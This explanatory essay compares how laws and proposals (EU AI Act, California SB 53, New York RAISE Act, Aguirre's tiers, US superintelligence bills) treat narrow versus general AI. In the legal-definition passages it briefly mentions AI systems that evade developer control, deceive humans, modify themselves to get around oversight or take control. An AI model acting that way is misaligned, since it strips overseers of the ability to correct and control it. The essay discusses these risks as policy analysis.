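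The debate is partly about where to put the safeguards. Developers can leave dangerous data out of training, but if they publish the model, someone else may be able to train it on that data. They can restrict who uses a tool, but this also slows down scientists who want it for vaccines. Governments can require companies that make DNA to check their orders, which works whether the design came from a narrow tool, a general system or a person.

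### Drexler's services

Narrow systems might also match a general one by working together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which AI consists of many services, each with a limited task. Someone who wants a bridge might use one service to produce designs, a second to test their strength and a third to estimate costs, then choose a design. Other services would develop new services, so the collection could keep gaining abilities. It could eventually do whatever a general agent could, although no single service would have a goal beyond its current task.

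That would remove one source of danger, a single agent with a long-term goal and a reason to protect itself. It wouldn't prevent misuse, since a criminal could order services too.

The standard objection is that agents will outcompete tools. The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that trades immediately. Agents can also learn faster, because they can choose which experiment to run or which information to look up next.

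Drexler's view allows for some of this, because a service may act without supervision as long as its task is limited. A trading program, for example, can be fast without having any goals outside the market. The objection shows that customers will want autonomy, but not that they will want one agent to do everything. It is harder to say whether they will keep the tasks limited. Aguirre (2025) reports in *Keep the Future Human* that AI companies were already shifting from assistants towards autonomous agents with broad abilities.

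Aguirre also points out that an agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes a 20-step task correctly only about 54 percent of the time, so it is well worth paying a person to check each step. At 99.9 percent per step, the agent succeeds about 98 percent of the time, and the person costs just as much but finds little to correct. As agents improve, employers will therefore have less reason to prefer supervised tools, unless the law gives them another.

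### When a general system can use narrow ones

A language model that plays mediocre chess can beat any human if it can run Stockfish and copy its moves. GPT-6.2 similarly used specialised models to design proteins. Testing a language model by itself can therefore underestimate what it can do with access to other programs.

The combination also changes who can use the narrow system. Some scientific tools are hard to operate without training, which keeps most people from misusing them. A language model that can run such a tool and explain the results removes part of that barrier. But if the tool is separate from the model, developers can put controls on the connection between them. A company could let everyone use its language model but allow only approved laboratories to connect it to a sensitive biological tool.

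### The European Union's general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has a set of rules for "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers need a way to tell whether their model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test with two parts:

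- Training took more than 10²³ operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. That is typical for a model with a billion adjustable numbers and a large amount of training data.
- The model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It admits that computing power is an imperfect measure of generality. But developers can estimate computing power fairly easily, and nobody could write a complete list of the tasks that make a model general.

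For example, the guidelines exclude a model trained to play chess or video games, even though its training took 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, because it can't generate language, images or video and can only do a narrow set of tasks. Neither reason depends on computing power, so a chess model trained with a million times more would also be excluded. A model that only transcribes speech passes both parts of the test but is still excluded because it is too narrow.

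Conversely, a model that fails the test can still qualify if it is unusually general. This might matter for AlphaFold 3, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as general-purpose. But it predicts the positions of atoms and doesn't write or draw, so it probably isn't general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. A tool that only designs proteins probably isn't either.

Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties, because the Act presumes that these models pose "systemic risk". They must test the models for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also add a model below that threshold to this category if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. But the category covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes narrow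 models even if they are dangerous.

The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules. Other parts of the Act regulate AI by its use, so they can also cover narrow systems. A program that ranks job applicants, for instance, can count as high-risk even if it can do little else.

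### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records a final round of amendments to the act in March 2026. Both laws use a combination of generality, computing power and revenue to determine what they cover.

Generality matters under both laws because they apply only to "foundation models", which California defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the New York definition). Eight billion people each doing one calculation every five seconds would need about two billion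 years to do that many.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones have lighter duties. New York originally based the threshold on spending instead. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a developer counted as large if it spent more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million in total. A start-up that had spent $200 million on training but earned almost nothing would have counted as large under the old rule but doesn't under the new one. Its model is no less dangerous, but the start-up may be less able to pay for compliance.

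Both laws also include dangerous capabilities in their definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, and lawmakers merged that definition into this one, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

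A biological design tool could give the same help with a weapon and still be outside both laws, because it isn't a frontier model. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this gap in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. But that finding is about foundation models and doesn't mention narrow ones.

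Combinations of systems can also fall outside the law. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, explains that companies that only build applications on other people's models aren't frontier developers under New York's law. A company that connects a licensed language model to a biological tool would therefore have no duties under that law, although the combination may do things that neither part can do alone.

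### The statement on superintelligence

Other proposals would stop some systems from being built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among its signatories.

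A note published with the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, and it excludes every narrow system, however dangerous. The note also says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, so the exclusion is deliberate. The description might also exclude a general system that was far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion but couldn't write a good novel, even though such a system could have everything it needed to take control.

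### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre, a physics professor, would apply the strictest rules to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he defines as competence at cognitive tasks. He argues that this combination makes humans so effective and would let machines replace them. Systems that lack one of these properties can be very useful and much easier to control.

He would enforce this partly through liability. Companies whose systems have all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the companies had been careful. A company whose system was weak, narrow or passive could claim an exemption and would normally pay only if it had been at fault. He also proposes tiers of regulation based on how many of the properties are strong:

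| Strong properties | To train the system | To release it |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | Approval in advance | Stricter safety case, including an off switch that nobody can remove |

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aguirre rates AlphaFold as strong in intelligence but not in generality, which puts it in the second row. Stockfish and a biological design tool that matches human experts belong there too. Counting strong properties therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless chess engine from a tool that could help someone design a weapon. Regulators would have to rely on the words "risk and use" to make that distinction.

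Generality can be hard to judge, as one of Aguirre's examples shows. He rates MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari video games without being told the rules, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That rating would require DeepMind to register MuZero before training it. But as with AlphaZero, each trained copy plays only one game, so the rating describes the training method better than it describes the copies.

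Aguirre would also cap training at 10²⁷ operations until countries agreed to lift the cap. The cap would apply whether or not a system is general, so it would cover an enormous chess network too. He would also count the training of any larger model that supplied training material. Queen, the small language model that plays chess, learned from explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, so its total would include all of Sol's training. Queen could still qualify for the narrow-system exemption from strict liability.

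### Two bills in the US Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill's definition of superintelligence resembles Aguirre's test. A system has to operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could get around human control. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to meet all three criteria.

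The bill wouldn't ban such systems. It would require developers to submit "advanced" AI for government testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who don't. The bill defines advanced AI as any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the state laws, this definition doesn't mention generality, so it would cover a chess engine trained with that many. Stockfish's small network almost certainly took far fewer operations to train.

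Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. It would also pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department wrote safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

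Descriptions of the ban differ on which systems it covers. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard, the introduced bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. GPT-6 Astra might already meet the first description, especially if "human" means an average person, but it could more easily fall short of the second.

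Both versions also include a system that could disempower humanity, whether or not it matches people at anything else. This capability test would probably still exclude a biological design tool, because the summary requires a system able to "plan and execute" the disempowerment, and such a tool can only propose designs.

Another part of the bill might cover the tool. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The deception criterion is broad enough that a literal reading could include Libratus, which bluffs at poker.

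Neither bill has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If that Congress does not pass the bills before it ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### How the rules treat four systems

Some of the verdicts in this table depend on how regulators or courts would interpret the wording.

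| Rule | Stockfish | AlphaFold | Biological design tool | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose rules | Outside | Probably outside | Probably outside | Covered, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| California and New York | Outside | Outside | Outside, unless it is also a frontier model | Covered above 10²⁶ operations |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside until it far exceeds everyone at nearly everything |
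| Aguirre's tiers | One property | One property | Usually one property | Two properties, or three if it can act alone |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing | Only above 10²⁶ operations | Only above 10²⁶ operations | Only above 10²⁶ operations | Covered above 10²⁶ operations |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Outside | Probably outside | Possibly banned as a precursor | Possibly banned already, depending on the wording |

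### Generality or dangerous capability

The best reason to regulate by generality is that nobody can list in advance everything a general system might do. Aguirre observes that a chess program may make moves that no human could predict, but it will only play chess. GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text, and it acquired abilities they hadn't foreseen. If a law applied only to systems with known dangerous capabilities, developers might not look for unknown ones. A test of generality also spares people who build chess engines or weather models from paperwork that wouldn't improve safety.

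Such laws need a practical way to identify general systems, and most use computing power, which becomes a less reliable measure over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, then after five years developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using only about 10²⁴, and a fixed threshold would miss the new model. Legislators can lower the threshold, but it would then cover more and more small developers.

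Regulating by dangerous capability avoids this problem and applies to narrow tools as well. It also addresses the harm directly, since a chemical weapon is just as harmful if a narrow system designed it. But someone has to test for the capability, usually after the system exists, and the testers may miss it. The capability also has to be described precisely, because "can deceive humans" covers a poker program and "can help design weapons" could cover a chemistry textbook. California's lawmakers dealt with the textbook problem by excluding risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

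The two approaches work better together. A law can reasonably use generality and computing power to decide which developers must look for dangers, since both can be checked before anyone knows what a system can do. The developer's findings should then determine the precautions. California and New York roughly follow this pattern for frontier models, but their laws leave out narrow tools with a known potential for mass harm. A separate rule for each field with such tools could cover them, as Biden's order did with its lower threshold for biological models. No one would have to decide whether the tools are general or intelligent.
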